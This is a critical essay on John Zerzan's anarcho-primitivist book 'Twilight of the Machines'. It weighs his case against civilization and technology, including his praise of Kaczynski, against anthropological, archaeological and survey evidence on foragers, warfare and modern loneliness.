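# John Zerzan's Twilight of the Machines and its case against technological mass society

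## The book and its argument that machine society completes civilization

*Twilight of the Machines* is a collection of short essays by John Zerzan, an American anarchist writer. Feral House, a small American press, published it in April 2008. The title alludes to Friedrich Nietzsche's *Twilight of the Idols*, as the North Coast Journal's reviewer notes. Zerzan argues that industrial and digital technology complete a process of domination that began when people took up farming, and that the only adequate response is to give up industrial life.

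Zerzan has degrees from Stanford University and San Francisco State University, according to the bookseller Past Forward's page on *Twilight of the Machines*. Since 1981 he has belonged to an anarchist community in Eugene, Oregon. The community became briefly famous in 1999 for vocally supporting rioters at the Seattle protests against the World Trade Organization, as described in his previous collection, *Running on Emptiness*. He developed his present views in five essays on time, language, number, art and agriculture, which the anarchist magazine *Fifth Estate* published between 1983 and 1988. The magazine's review, *John Zerzan's Twilight of the Machines* (2009), traces most of the book's contents to *Green Anarchy*, a magazine Zerzan helped edit. He also wrote occasionally for *Telos*, a journal of critical theory.

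The book has a preface and sixteen chapters in two parts. Part I, "Origins of the Crisis", deals with language, patriarchy, war, the religions of the Axial Age (the middle centuries of the first millennium BC) and the city, and closes with an interview from the magazine *Species Traitor*. Part II, "The Crisis of Civilization", opens with the title essay and turns to the present. Most of the case against technology appears in three essays in this part, "The Modern Anti-World" (chapter 10), "Why Primitivism?" (chapter 13) and "Breaking Point?" (chapter 15).

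### Terms

Zerzan calls himself a primitivist. Anarcho-primitivism is the anarchist view that farming, cities and industry are themselves sources of domination, and that the model of a free society is the life of foragers, who hunt and gather rather than farm.

Zerzan uses "civilization" to mean the way of life that began with the domestication of plants and animals about 10,000 years ago. Domestication is their control and taming, and he extends the word to people. A summary of his 2005 lecture *Green Anarchy, Primitivism, and the Critique of Technology* adds the division of labour and industrial technology to the definition of civilization. That longer definition makes industry part of civilization by definition, but Zerzan needs this to be a discovery about history.

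The division of labour is the splitting of work into specialised roles. Symbolic culture includes language, art, number, ritual and other systems of signs, which Zerzan holds displace direct experience. A mass society is a large, standardised society of strangers, unlike a community whose members know one another face to face. Technoculture is his word for a culture in which people conduct daily life through advanced technology. A techno-fix is an attempt to use more technology to solve a problem, often one that technology caused.

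### From the first crops to the network

Zerzan develops the argument across several essays, mostly out of order, starting from a claim about prehistory. In *Why Primitivism?*, Zerzan (2002) writes that anthropologists since the mid-1960s have abandoned Thomas Hobbes's picture of life before the state as "nasty, brutish, and short". He says most foragers had ample free time, considerable equality between the sexes, a habit of sharing and no organised violence. Much of his argument depends on whether the evidence supports this account.

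About 400 generations ago, people began to breed animals and plant crops. Zerzan sees this as the start of the human effort to control nature, and genetic engineering as its latest form.

The control extends to people through the division of labour, which Zerzan (2004), in *The Modern Anti-World*, calls the motor of social complexity. Specialists feel competent but have lost most other skills, so they depend on a system they can barely influence. In "Breaking Point?" Zerzan adds that class society began with the division of labour.

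Zerzan is somewhat unclear about whether the division of labour or domestication came first. He calls the division of labour the foundation of domestication, which puts it earlier, but he also quotes the anthropologist Ernest Gellner, who wrote that before domestication the division of labour had no possibility of growing in scale. The best reading is probably that a little specialisation made farming possible, and farming then let specialisation grow. Zerzan does not spell this out, but it would at least give him a reason to expect the process to reinforce itself.

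Symbolic culture has a similar effect on experience. Words and numbers come between people and things, and measured time comes between people and the present. Zerzan describes the choice at the start of history as one between presence and representation, and he counts computer simulation as the newest kind of representation. The dating is awkward here too. As the *Fifth Estate* reviewer points out, Zerzan concedes in the *Species Traitor* interview that speech may be up to half a million years old. If so, people had language for a very long time before they domesticated anything.

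Industry turns this divided society into a mass society. "Breaking Point?" stresses that Enlightenment thought and mass production arose at nearly the same time, in late eighteenth-century Europe. Zerzan thinks the two are connected, because the philosophers wanted universal laws and reason, the factories made uniform goods, and together they replaced many local ways of living with a single pattern. He argues that expansion relieved the pressure for centuries, as in the eastward growth of the Holy Roman Empire, the European invasion of the Americas and the westward movement in North America, but that the frontiers are now gone.

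Zerzan argues that digital technology extends civilization to the places and parts of life it had not yet reached. There is now one civilization, he writes, with "virtually nothing left outside the system". He points to China's rapid industrialisation and to changes in daily life, where distinct places give way to what the travel writer Pico Iyer calls "airport culture" and virtual worlds offer a substitute for the one people have lost. He rejects the idea that the internet decentralises power, arguing that admirers of free software and of Indymedia, a network of activist news sites, forget the factories, toxic materials and industrial accidents behind every device.

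Zerzan argues that machine society completes civilization by extending the control that began with the domestication of a few species to nearly everything, including the people who exercise it. In the title essay, he describes the result as "a landscape of emptiness, grief, stress, boredom, anxiety".

### Why the machine comes before capitalism

Most radical critics of industrial society would agree with much of this but blame capitalism. In "Breaking Point?" Zerzan answers them by quoting Jacques Ellul, the French author of *The Technological Society*: "Capitalism did not create our world; the machine did." Zerzan does not deny the importance of class rule, but he thinks the problem is older than capitalism. Capitalism is a few centuries old, and on his account people were already dividing labour and controlling nature thousands of years earlier. A revolution that removed the owners and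 kept the factories would leave the older problem in place. He says that past revolutions did exactly this, and that production remained dominant whichever party won.

This argument puts Zerzan at odds with the Left. Karl Marx regarded industrial civilization as a permanent achievement. Michael Hardt and Antonio Negri, in *Empire* (2000), still look for "alternatives within modernity" and expect new communicative and biological technologies to help bring about communism. Zerzan treats their book as proof that the Left wants to take over technological society. In 2006 he made the same charge against South America's leftist governments, accusing them of co-opting indigenous resistance to serve production.

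Postmodernism threatens his position more directly. Writers such as Jacques Derrida deny that anyone can step outside language and signs to an unmediated reality, and many postmodernists distrust stories about origins and theories of society as a whole. Zerzan needs an unmediated reality for people to return to, an origin story because he says that alienation began at some time, and a theory of society as a whole. He rarely argues the point with Derrida at length, and more often treats postmodernism as a symptom, the outlook of people who have already given up.

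### What he takes from Spengler, Freud and the Frankfurt School

Zerzan takes the outline of his story from Oswald Spengler, the German author of *The Decline of the West*. Spengler thought that industrial civilization would destroy nature and then itself, and he expected its end fairly soon. Zerzan calls him a nationalist and reactionary but still ranks his book as the masterwork of world history.

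Zerzan draws on Sigmund Freud's argument in *Civilization and Its Discontents* that civilization cannot exist without repression, because work and culture require a permanent ban on instinctual freedom. Freud concluded that neurosis spreads as civilization does. Herbert Marcuse later tried to soften this view in *Eros and Civilization* by distinguishing necessary repression from a surplus that society could drop, and he hoped to turn work into free play. Zerzan finds this attempt desperate and sides with Freud, holding that civilization is beyond reform.

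Zerzan takes the idea that the history of civilization is a history of renunciation from Theodor Adorno and Max Horkheimer, of the Frankfurt School of social theory. Their central image in *Dialectic of Enlightenment* is Odysseus resisting the song of the Sirens. Zerzan turns the idea of renunciation into a general claim that people get less out of civilization than they put in.

None of these writers concluded, as Zerzan does, that people should leave civilization because it is repressive. Freud thought civilization was worth the repression because he believed a state of nature would be far harder to bear. Adorno and Horkheimer, as Zerzan says, shared Hobbes's view of early life. Zerzan's conclusion therefore depends on a claim he adds to theirs, that foragers lived well, because if they lived badly, his sources would support putting up with civilization.

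### Kaczynski

Chapter 12, *Overman and Unabomber*, compares Nietzsche with Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and injured 23 in the United States between 1978 and 1995. Zerzan prefers Kaczynski on almost every count. Nietzsche defended hierarchy, never questioned culture itself and looked for salvation in art and the individual will. Kaczynski saw that industrial life frustrates the individual at a basic level, and concluded that people must destroy the industrial system. Zerzan endorses that diagnosis and the ideal of small, face-to-face communities. He mentions but does not develop Kaczynski's idea of the "power process", the human need to set goals, work for them and reach them with some independence. He criticises both men for their lack of interest in the condition of women.

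The essay doesn't discuss the bombings or the victims, though it describes David Kaczynski, who identified his brother to the FBI, as having betrayed him. In "Whose Unabomber?" (1995), reprinted in *Running on Emptiness*, Zerzan had objected that mail bombs are too random because they could easily kill children or postal workers, and he called such harm unjustifiable. But he also asked whether it is really unethical to try to stop people whose work threatens life on such a scale. He therefore rejected the method because of its collateral harm, but the earlier essay doesn't make clear what he thought of violence against the intended targets. *Twilight of the Machines* praises Kaczynski without repeating the objection to mail bombs.

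### Whether destruction had to follow

In "Why Primitivism?" Zerzan writes that the path from domestication "inevitably brought all-enveloping destruction" and that it "was in no way necessary". These claims are compatible, because people could have avoided taking the path even if destruction was inevitable once they took it. But the claims need different evidence, and Zerzan gives good evidence for only one of them.

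Zerzan argues that farming was avoidable by citing archaeological evidence that many groups tried agriculture or herding and later went back to foraging, while others refused for generations to copy neighbours who farmed. This is the right kind of evidence for avoidability, but it also counts against the idea that farming inevitably leads to total destruction, because some groups farmed for a time and then stopped without that result. It also conflicts with his statement in "Breaking Point?" that technological systems "never retreat, they only advance".

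Zerzan could reply that people can turn back early on, but not once cities and armies have grown up around the fields. Some passages in "Breaking Point?" suggest this view, such as his claim that the system is in debt to the structures it built during its expansion and that each new solution deepens the problem. For this reply to work, he would have to say roughly where the point of no return lies and what keeps people from turning back, and he does neither. Mostly he lists present damage, such as extinctions, dead zones in the oceans, depression and new diseases. This list might show that industrial civilization is destructive, but not that the first farmers made the damage certain or that farming deserves more blame than, say, fossil fuels.

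Zerzan may mean only that destruction will continue for as long as civilization does, because nothing inside civilization can stop it. This more modest reading fits his belief that escape is possible, but his argument then depends entirely on the claim that nobody can repair society piece by piece.

Zerzan calls society as an indivisible whole the "totality". He holds that nobody can accept the totality and also criticise it honestly, and that it absorbs every alternative. His best argument concerns supply chains. A mobile phone requires mines and factories, so someone who wants to keep the phone cannot consistently wish all of them away. This shows that some parts of industrial society depend on others, but to rule out partial reform he would need to show that every part depends on every other. The way he uses the idea of totality also shields it from evidence, because he can count a failed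 reform as confirmation and explain a successful one as the system updating its methods of control.

Zerzan also quotes Adorno's claim that in a fully integrated society it is pointless to look for a particular cause, because the only cause left is society as a whole. His approval of this claim is odd, because a few pages later he names the machine and the division of labour as the causes.

In "The Modern Anti-World," Zerzan compares his position to nineteenth-century abolitionism, whose adherents also seemed extreme for accepting nothing short of an end to slavery. The comparison shows that an uncompromising demand can be right. But slavery was one institution, and countries abolished it while keeping their farms, cities and factories. If anything, the example suggests that a society can survive the loss of a central institution.

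Jason McQuinn, an anarchist editor who shares much of Zerzan's hostility to industrial society, criticizes it without rejecting all division of labour. In *John Zerzan's "Twilight of the Machines"*, he distinguishes forced from freely chosen division of labour. If one person likes to hunt and another to gather, and they share the food, neither is alienated. People become alienated when they cannot leave their roles, and McQuinn agrees that the more elaborate a technical system becomes, the more likely it is to need force. He still concludes that modern industry is far past the point at which free people would choose it. This seems a better argument than Zerzan's because it makes domination a matter of degree, which allows for improvement, and because critics can use it to work out what to look for in a given technology.

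### What the book asks for

The last chapter, "Finding Our Way Back Home", calls for the "voluntary abandonment of the industrial mode of existence". Zerzan describes this as a healing return, not a sacrifice. He looks for guidance to indigenous peoples who have kept a spiritual tie to the land. He considers the age of politics over, so he proposes no party or programme. His language is harsher in "Breaking Point?", where he says that an overthrow must take place. He does not explain how an overthrow would be compatible with voluntary abandonment, or what should happen to people who prefer to keep living in industrial society.

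Zerzan writes almost nothing in these essays about how the transition would happen. He hopes that growing unease will produce a rapid cultural shift, and he warns readers against just waiting for a collapse. "The Modern Anti-World" ends with the idea that everything people need is already there once they remove what blocks their way. He says the fear that people would lose too much by leaving civilization rests on "fictitious scary scenarios". When the book came out, farms fed nearly all of the world's roughly 6.7 billion people, and he does not say what they would eat instead.

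## The evidence from prehistory and anthropology

Zerzan's case depends on the claim that foragers lived well, with free time, equality between the sexes, sharing and no organised violence. In "Why Primitivism?" he writes that our Paleolithic ancestors led "mainly peaceful, egalitarian, and healthy lives for about two million years". The findings he cites from that period are the cooking of tubers 1.9 million years ago and sea travel 800,000 years ago. Both are evidence of intelligence, but neither shows whether people shared food or how men treated women. For evidence of those things, he relies mostly on anthropologists' accounts of foragers who survived into recent times.

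Zerzan traces the favourable view of foragers to "Man the Hunter", a 1966 conference at the University of Chicago. The anthropologists Richard Lee and Irven DeVore organised it, and Marshall Sahlins used Lee's data there to present foragers as the "original affluent society", as *The Politics of Egalitarianism* recounts. Zerzan also cites Adrienne Zihlman, one of the anthropologists who turned attention from men's hunting to women's gathering. But *The roles and values of wild foods in agricultural systems* concludes from the conference that foragers were "above all different from one another". If so, it is risky to take any one group as a model of life before farming.

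### Free time

In *The !Kung San* (1979), Lee reports on more than three years of fieldwork with about 1,000 people in northern Botswana, whom older writers call Bushmen. His early count of working hours covered four weeks at one camp in 1964 and included only the time people spent getting food. Sahlins reported the result as a working week of about 15 hours. When Lee added toolmaking, food preparation and housework, the total rose to about 44.5 hours for men and 40.1 for women. The women's total may still be too low because it leaves out childcare.

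A 40-hour work week today also excludes cooking and cleaning, so the fair comparison is between total hours of work. *Work time and market integration in the original affluent society* makes this comparison across societies and finds that men's work rises from around 45 hours a week to 55 as they move into fully commercial labour. Women work nearly 55 hours throughout. Zerzan's claim about free time therefore has some support for men and little for women. The study also links men's extra hours to markets, so it doesn't show that farming caused them.

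The evidence on whether farming takes more effort than foraging is mixed. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* reports that traditional farmers use more energy each day than foragers, and suggests that early farmers accepted extra work for a more secure food supply. *Sedentary behavior and cardiovascular disease risk* treats subsistence farming and foraging as equally strenuous.

Some foragers worked much longer than the !Kung. Kaczynski (2008), in *The Truth About Primitive Life*, estimates more than 60 hours a week for the Siriono of Bolivia, who lived mainly by hunting and gathering but also grew a few crops. He also makes a good argument against assuming that foragers in richer country had easier lives. Equality was least likely where wild food was abundant enough to make work light, because people there tended to settle, accumulate wealth and form hierarchies, as they did on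 the Northwest Coast of North America.

### War

In *On the Origins of War*, Zerzan (2006) calls war "a staple of civilization". He argues that late in the Paleolithic, specialisation produced small inequalities, which archaeologists detect in the differing amounts of goods at hearths. People then used ritual to hold their strained groups together, and symbols made it easier to attack a faceless enemy. Farming gave groups land and surpluses to fight over, and it eventually supported full-time soldiers, whom Zerzan dates to 4500 BC in the Near East. He takes fortified Jericho, from about 7500 BC, as the first reliable archaeological evidence of warfare.

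Zerzan's own examples don't quite support a claim that foragers had no organised violence. He says that early fights rarely lasted more than half an hour and that both sides withdrew if someone died. The Wintu of northern California called off hostilities once someone was injured. These limits on fighting between groups suggest that foragers had a milder form of organised violence.

The best-known case against Zerzan is *War Before Civilization* (1996), in which the archaeologist Lawrence Keeley argued that war was common before states existed and often killed a larger share of the population than modern wars do. Zerzan dismisses Keeley in an endnote for overlooking the connection between agriculture and systematic warfare. The complaint is fair for some of Keeley's evidence, since many of his deadliest cases involve village farmers in places like New Guinea and Amazonia, but it does not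 address his evidence about foragers.

The evidence from prehistory includes Jebel Sahaba, a cemetery in Sudan's Nile valley that is at least 13,400 years old and long predates farming there. Isabelle Crevecoeur and colleagues re-examined 61 skeletons from the site in 2021 and found injuries on 41 of them, many from projectiles. Some people had both healed and unhealed injuries, so they had survived one attack before another. The researchers inferred repeated raids or ambushes rather than a single massacre. Archaeologists excavated the cemetery in the 1960s, so Zerzan could have discussed it.

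Nataruk, near Lake Turkana in Kenya, is a more doubtful case. Marta Mirazón Lahr and colleagues reported in 2016 that 10 of 12 fairly complete forager skeletons, about 10,000 years old, had signs of violent death. Christopher Stojanowski and colleagues replied that some of the damage to the skulls could have happened after death and that the bodies may have come from ordinary burials. Even without Nataruk, Jebel Sahaba shows that groups could attack one another repeatedly without farming, though not how often they did so elsewhere.

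Some specialists do agree with Zerzan that war is recent. Ferguson, an anthropologist at Rutgers University, argues that war has identifiable starting points around the world, none more than 10,000 years old. Fry, in *War*, also calls it recent and attributes it to social complexity. The archaeologist Michael Shanks, in *Archaeology and the Origins of War* (2004), gives an even later date for war in the Near East, about 3000 BC. The historian Walter Scheidel objected that this date follows from Shanks's definition of war, because only states can wage war if it requires armies of thousands and a bureaucracy.

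Much of the dispute is about definitions, and Fry criticises scholars on the other side for defining war too broadly. But Zerzan's claim is about organised violence, which is much broader than war between states. Fry's explanation also supports Zerzan less than it seems to, because the foragers of the Northwest Coast had complex societies without farming. If complexity causes war, domestication is only one way that war can arise.

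Foragers also differed greatly in how violent they were. Kaczynski cites surprise raids among the Andaman Islanders, in which attackers shot the adults who could not escape and adopted the uninjured children. He also notes that deliberate killing was almost unknown among the Siriono. He thinks forager violence was relatively innocuous compared with modern warfare. That seems right about its scale, though a small band could lose a large share of its members in one raid.

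### Women, sharing and health

The book's essay *Patriarchy, Civilization, And The Origins Of Gender* gives an economic explanation of equality between the sexes. Zerzan writes that foraging bands got about 80 percent of their food from gathering, which women mostly did. He argues that because whoever obtained food also distributed it, women largely decided where a band camped and when it moved. Lee's estimate for the !Kung is lower, with gathering providing about two-thirds of the diet. Lee also warns that dominance in one sphere does not necessarily lead to dominance in another, so women could supply most of the food without having an equal say in marriage or politics.

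The essay creates a problem for Zerzan's chronology. He identifies the sexual division of labour as the earliest division of labour and the root of domination, and says that the "gender revolution had won the day" by the Upper Paleolithic, with masculine and feminine signs in cave art about 35,000 years ago. On this account, domination had begun among foragers some 25,000 years before farming, but "Why Primitivism?" describes life right up to farming as largely equal. The !Kung, the most popular example of forager equality, also divide hunting and gathering by sex.

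Evidence that women hunted would show that the division of labour between the sexes was looser than anthropologists once thought. Abigail Anderson and colleagues surveyed reports on 63 foraging societies in 2023 and found evidence of women hunting in 50 of them. Vivek Venkataraman and colleagues checked the survey in 2024 and objected to how it selected and coded societies. They accept that women sometimes hunt but conclude that the division of labour is real. The two sides mainly disagree about how often women hunted, and counting the societies where they ever did can't settle that.

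Kaczynski uses the same kind of ethnography as Zerzan to collect evidence against sexual equality among hunter-gatherers. Among the !Kung, men did about two-thirds of the talking in mixed discussions, and families married girls in their early teens to much older men. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull wrote that Mbuti women, in the forests of central Africa, were in no way men's social inferiors, but he also described husbands beating their wives. In parts of Australia, men beat young women who ran away from forced marriages.

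Zerzan could reply with the argument of Eleanor Leacock, an anthropologist he cites, who attributed male domination in surviving band societies to colonialism. Contact with outsiders certainly changed many of these societies, and the !Kung had probably traded with farmers and herders for a couple of thousand years. But this reply also undermines Zerzan's favourable examples. As Kaczynski says, recent foragers show a good deal of male dominance, and without them as evidence we know almost nothing about relations between the sexes in prehistory.

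Newer evidence complicates the idea that farming brought patriarchy. In 2025 Eren Yüncü and colleagues published a study of ancient DNA from Çatalhöyük, a farming settlement in Turkey founded about 9,000 years ago. They found that households were organised largely through the maternal line, and that girls received more grave goods than boys. These findings are hard to reconcile with a general rule that farming made women subordinate from the beginning, though they don't prove that women held power at Çatalhöyük.

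Zerzan's claim about sharing is better supported, provided that sharing doesn't have to mean generosity. Many foragers divided meat according to strict rules and quarrelled about the portions, and Mbuti women hid some of the catch to avoid giving it away. Kaczynski fairly compares the rules to taxes, but a society that makes reluctant people share is still sharing. The Mbuti had to enforce their equality, so they treated failure to share in time of need as a crime and used ridicule and ostracism against anyone who tried to take charge.

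The claim about health is the weakest. *Longevity Among Hunter-Gatherers* (Gurven and Kaplan 2007) found that only about 57 percent of children in the forager populations it studied reached age 15. Those who became adults often lived into their sixties or seventies, even though the average lifespan was low. Farming families lost children at broadly similar rates before modern medicine and sanitation. Today about 4 percent of children worldwide die before age five. "Why Primitivism?" lists AIDS, Ebola and antibiotic-resistant tuberculosis among the failures of modern life, but does not mention this fall in child deaths, which is probably the greatest benefit of industrial society.

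### How Zerzan chooses his evidence

Aragorn!, an anarchist writer who reviewed the book for *Anarchy: A Journal of Desire Armed* in 2009, objects that anarcho-primitivists have adopted one school of anthropology in an honest dispute. He argues that if the same evidence permits different conclusions, the reason for choosing one has little to do with the evidence. This goes too far, because evidence can favour one side without settling the question. His example is also poor. He says Zerzan sides with Sahlins against Gananath Obeyesekere, but those two argued about how Hawaiians understood Captain Cook, which has no bearing on how foragers lived.

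The objection works better for war, where Ferguson and Fry disagree with Keeley. Zerzan answers that his view is now mainstream and underlies everything from undergraduate courses to field research. He is right that few anthropologists still defend Hobbes's picture, but many reject Zerzan's as well.

Kaczynski's accusation is more personal, even though *Twilight of the Machines* treats him warmly. In a critique of Zerzan's earlier essays, he argues that anarcho-primitivists have built a myth by leaving out whatever conflicts with their ideals. He wrote to Zerzan four times asking for evidence of sexual equality among foragers. By Kaczynski's account, Zerzan sent a page on which the anthropologist Nancy Bonvillain says that foraging bands have perhaps the greatest potential for equality, but not the pages on which she describes male dominance among the Eskimos. Zerzan replied that Kaczynski's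 sources were out of date and that he had found few credible ones that contradicted his own view. He refused permission to publish the letters, so only one side of the exchange is public.

Kaczynski is selective too. He admits that he emphasises the unattractive facts, and he wrote in prison with limited access to the original studies. Allen, in *The Woods*, replies that much of Kaczynski's account celebrates primitive life, especially its meaningful work. Kaczynski would accept some of this, since he thinks nomadic foragers had more autonomy and less chronic stress than modern people, and he agrees with Zerzan that civilization was a disaster. His criticism of Zerzan's evidence is persuasive partly because he had no political reason to want foragers to look bad.

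### What would follow if foragers lived well

If many foragers did have more autonomy and less anxiety than people have now, Kaczynski seems right to infer that chronic stress and depression are not inevitable parts of human life. But this would not show that domestication causes them, because foragers also differ from office workers in the size of their communities, their exposure to markets, their physical activity and much else. To single out domestication, Zerzan would need to compare foragers with small-scale farmers who otherwise live similarly, and show that most of the harm appears with the move to farming. The findings on men's working hours point to markets instead, and Çatalhöyük suggests that farming and male dominance did not always arrive together.

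Most foragers on record lived at well below one person per square kilometre. The world has about 130 million square kilometres of land outside the ice sheets, so even at that density, foraging would support about 130 million people, less than 2 percent of the more than 8 billion alive today. The true figure would probably be much lower, because a lot of that land is desert, tundra or mountain. Aragorn! says that critics are wrong to attribute a mass die-off to Zerzan, who has not proposed one. But even if every couple had only one child, the population would take about six generations to fall to 130 million, and people would have to keep farming the whole time.

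## The evidence from computing, social isolation and technical remedies

Zerzan's claims about the present are easier to test than his claims about prehistory because he made a forecast and cited surveys. In chapter 14, *Second-Best Life*, he discusses Second Life, an online world that the San Francisco company Linden Lab opened in 2003. Users move through it as avatars, animated figures who never grow old or put on weight. He thinks people go there because their physical surroundings have become lonely and damaged, and he compares the attraction to the comfort many religions find in the supernatural.

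He treats virtual worlds as the latest in a long series of substitutes. Each new technology, he argues, is presented as an improvement but is a substitute for what earlier technologies took away. People accept it because the earlier technologies have already narrowed what they want and can do. His examples include drugs for the 70 million Americans with insomnia, Viagra, and online grieving in place of sitting with the bereaved.

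Insomnia fits this pattern fairly well. In 2015 Gandhi Yetish and colleagues reported that under 3 percent of the people they asked in small-scale societies had chronic insomnia, compared with 10 to 30 percent in industrial societies. But those small-scale societies included the Tsimane of Bolivia, who grow crops, so the finding points to industrial life more than to farming. Other technologies, such as cataract surgery and anaesthetics, don't fit the pattern, because they relieve suffering that people had long before they had machines.

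### Did virtual worlds become the norm?

Virtual worlds depend on their users more than most technologies do. People create the avatars, keep one another company and pay to keep the worlds running. Zerzan therefore expects virtuality to spread through society and become the norm, but "only with our active consent".

Many people in business expected the same thing. In 2007 the research firm Gartner predicted that 80 percent of active internet users would have a "second life" in a virtual world by the end of 2011. Second Life peaked at about 88,000 people online at once in 2009, and had about a million regular users in 2013. Facebook renamed itself Meta in 2021 and promoted a similar world, Horizon Worlds, which had fewer than 200,000 monthly users a year later. Meta's virtual reality division lost more than $60 billion between 2020 and 2024. The main success is Roblox, a platform of user-built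 games with more than 100 million daily users in 2025, but most of them play on phones and other flat screens.

Zerzan was wrong if he meant immersive worlds like Second Life, but right if he meant that people would conduct more and more of their lives through screens, which was a much safer prediction in 2008. The failure of Horizon Worlds is also some evidence against his view that the system absorbs every alternative, since one of the world's richest companies spent years offering people a second reality and most weren't interested.

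On social media, people can consent to using platforms they dislike because everyone else uses them. In *World Happiness Report 2026* (Helliwell, Layard and colleagues, 2026), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein discusses a study in which many young people would demand a significant sum to give up Instagram and TikTok on their own, but would pay to remove both from their whole community. This supports Zerzan's sense that refusing a technology alone is hard. But people can also refuse together without giving up industry, as when Australia raised the minimum age for ten social media platforms from 13 to 16 in December 2025.

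### The missing confidants

Zerzan's main statistical evidence of isolation comes from a survey. In "Breaking Point?", dated October 2006, he writes that the typical American has two close friends, down from three 19 years earlier, and that the number of people without a single friend or confidant has tripled. He connects this to a technoculture that advertises its "connectivity" as people grow lonelier.

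His source is McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2006). *Social Isolation in America* used the General Social Survey, a long-running national survey of American adults. Interviewers asked people face to face to name those with whom they had discussed "matters important to you" over the last six months. Answers came from 1,531 people in 1985 and 1,467 in 2004. Between those years, the average number of names fell from 2.94 to 2.08, the most common number fell from three to zero, and the share of people who gave no names rose from 10.0 to 24.6 percent.

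Zerzan wrongly describes the question as one about close friends. Respondents could name a spouse or a parent, and they could leave out a close friend with whom they only talked about football. He also omits McPherson and colleagues' warning, in their abstract, that the data might overstate the number of isolated people.

In 2009 the sociologist Claude Fischer argued in *The 2004 GSS Finding of Shrunken Social Networks* that the result was almost certainly an artefact of how the survey worked. By then the survey's staff had found that they had wrongly recorded 41 people as naming no one. Correcting this changed the weighted figures only slightly, to 8.1 percent in 1985 and 22.6 percent in 2004, but Fischer had broader objections.

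Other survey questions gave very different answers. In 2002 only about 5 percent of respondents lacked a friend or relative close enough to discuss personal problems with, even though interviewers told them not to count co-workers or family at home. Of the people who named no confidants in 2004, 80 percent said they kept in touch with at least three friends or relatives.

Fischer also found increases in isolation among people who seemed unlikely to be isolated. Among those who belonged to four or more types of organisation, the share naming no one rose from under 3 percent in 1987 to 14.9 percent in 2004. He suspected a technical error or fatigue, because the 2004 interviewers asked for names near the end of a long interview, just after demanding questions about organisations.

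McPherson, Smith-Lovin and Brashears (2009), in *Models and Marginals*, agreed that the 2004 data contained too many zeros. They modeled how people gain and lose confidants, used the model to predict how many people should have none, and treated the surplus as suspect. This made 208 of the 356 zeros in 2004 suspect, and 42 of the 136 in 1985. Removing them left about 6 percent of people isolated in 1985 and 10 percent in 2004. They called this a very conservative estimate, and still found that the average person had lost about one confidant. According to *Sociologists debate* (2009), a release from the American Sociological Association, McPherson blamed the media for relying on the simple percentages instead of the models. Zerzan also relied on the simple percentages.

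Later researchers disagreed about what had gone wrong. *Buddy system* (Lewis, 2013) reprints the abstract of a study by Anthony Paik and Kenneth Sanchagrin, who found that some interviewers in 2004 had recorded highly improbable numbers of isolated people. An interviewer who records no names has fewer follow-up questions to ask. Paik and Sanchagrin concluded that the apparent shrinkage was an artefact of interviewers failing to get names.

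Lee and Bearman (2017), in *Important Matters in Political Context*, doubt that interviewers made much difference. They note that the 2004 survey, unlike the others, took place during the autumn of a presidential election. The number of names people gave dropped sharply around the first televised debate, which suggests that they had begun to hear "important matters" as "political matters". Most people discuss politics with fewer friends than they do health or money.

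Fischer seems to be right about isolation, given that the original study's own model discards more than half of the 2004 zeros. The fall in the average number of confidants is harder to dismiss. The Pew Research Center concluded from its own survey in 2009 that isolation had hardly changed since 1985 but that most Americans had fewer people with whom they discussed important matters. *Transformation of social relationships in COVID-19 America* (Lee, Lee and Hartmann, 2023) reports averages of 1.6 to 1.7 confidants among 41,033 Americans surveyed between 2020 and 2022. Between 13 and 16 percent named no one, and about half of those said they had nothing important to discuss. The respondents were online volunteers, so the comparison with 1985 is rough, but no national survey since 1985 has found networks as large.

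The same researchers found that between 1972 and 2018, Americans came to spend more social evenings with relatives, about as many with friends and fewer with neighbours. The decline in evenings with neighbours is probably the best evidence here for Zerzan's complaint about lost community, since he cares more about people sharing a place than about how many confidants they have.

The internet is hard to blame for whatever happened by 2004. Lee and Bearman note that Facebook had opened that February and had fewer than a million members during the survey. This rules out social media, but not email or the web, which most American adults already used. But Lee and Bearman also report that people who use newer technology tend to have larger networks. Comparing 1985 with 2004 can't show what industry did to community, let alone what farming did, because the society was already industrial in 1985.

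Zerzan's other figures on isolation are weaker. He says that census data show a "correspondingly sharp rise" in single-person households, but their share of American households rose only from about 24 percent in 1985 to about 27 percent in 2005. Most of the postwar increase came before 1985. He also mentions a rapidly rising suicide rate in Japan. Suicides there peaked at more than 34,000 in 2003 and fell to about 20,000 in 2024, while nearly everyone there acquired a smartphone.

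### Does digital technology make people lonely?

Researchers now have far better evidence on this question than Zerzan had. Most of it is about social media, and most is correlational. *Exploring the relationship between social media use and loneliness in adolescents* (2026) pools 67 studies of more than 81,000 young people and finds a correlation of 0.16 between social media use and loneliness, which accounts for under 3 percent of the variation in loneliness. The correlation is only 0.07 for time spent on social media, but 0.29 for problematic use, which resembles addiction.

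What people do online seems to matter more than how long they spend there. *Social media use, online experiences, and loneliness among young adults* (2025) followed 1,632 people in Britain and found that those who spent more time online were lonelier, but that use of Facebook, Instagram or Twitter made no difference. Dating app users were lonelier than average, and WhatsApp users were less lonely. These correlations are hard to interpret, because loneliness is an obvious reason to join a dating app.

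Experiments can separate cause from correlation. *Digital bridges to social connection* (2025) combines five trials that assigned some young people to cut back on social media. Their loneliness fell slightly on average, but the result is compatible with no effect. The evidence on depression is stronger. May, Malouff and Meynadier (2025), in *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, combined ten trials with 1,491 participants and found a small but clear reduction in symptoms. Participants knew whether they had cut back, which may have influenced how they said they felt.

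For older people the effect may be the opposite. *How social media use and abuse are related to social cognition* (2026) describes an experiment in which older adults who received social media training became less lonely than a control group, although other studies found no link.

These trials have a limitation that favours Zerzan. A teenager who quits Instagram for a month still has friends who make their plans there, so the trial can't show what would happen if they all quit. Studies of whole populations come closer to showing this. Helliwell and colleagues report an analysis of 30 European countries that used differences in local internet speed to estimate the effect of internet use on wellbeing. The estimated effect was strongly negative for the youngest adults, near zero for people in middle age and slightly positive for baby boomers. These estimates are reliable only if internet speed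 affects wellbeing solely through internet use, which may not be true if places with faster internet differ in other ways.

Contributors to the same volume disagree about how much social media explains the decline in young people's wellbeing. Jonathan Haidt and Zach Rausch, prominent critics of social media, argue that it contributed substantially to the rise in mental illness among adolescents in many Western countries. The editors call heavy use an important part of the explanation in some countries, but note that young people in Latin America use social media heavily and still have high wellbeing.

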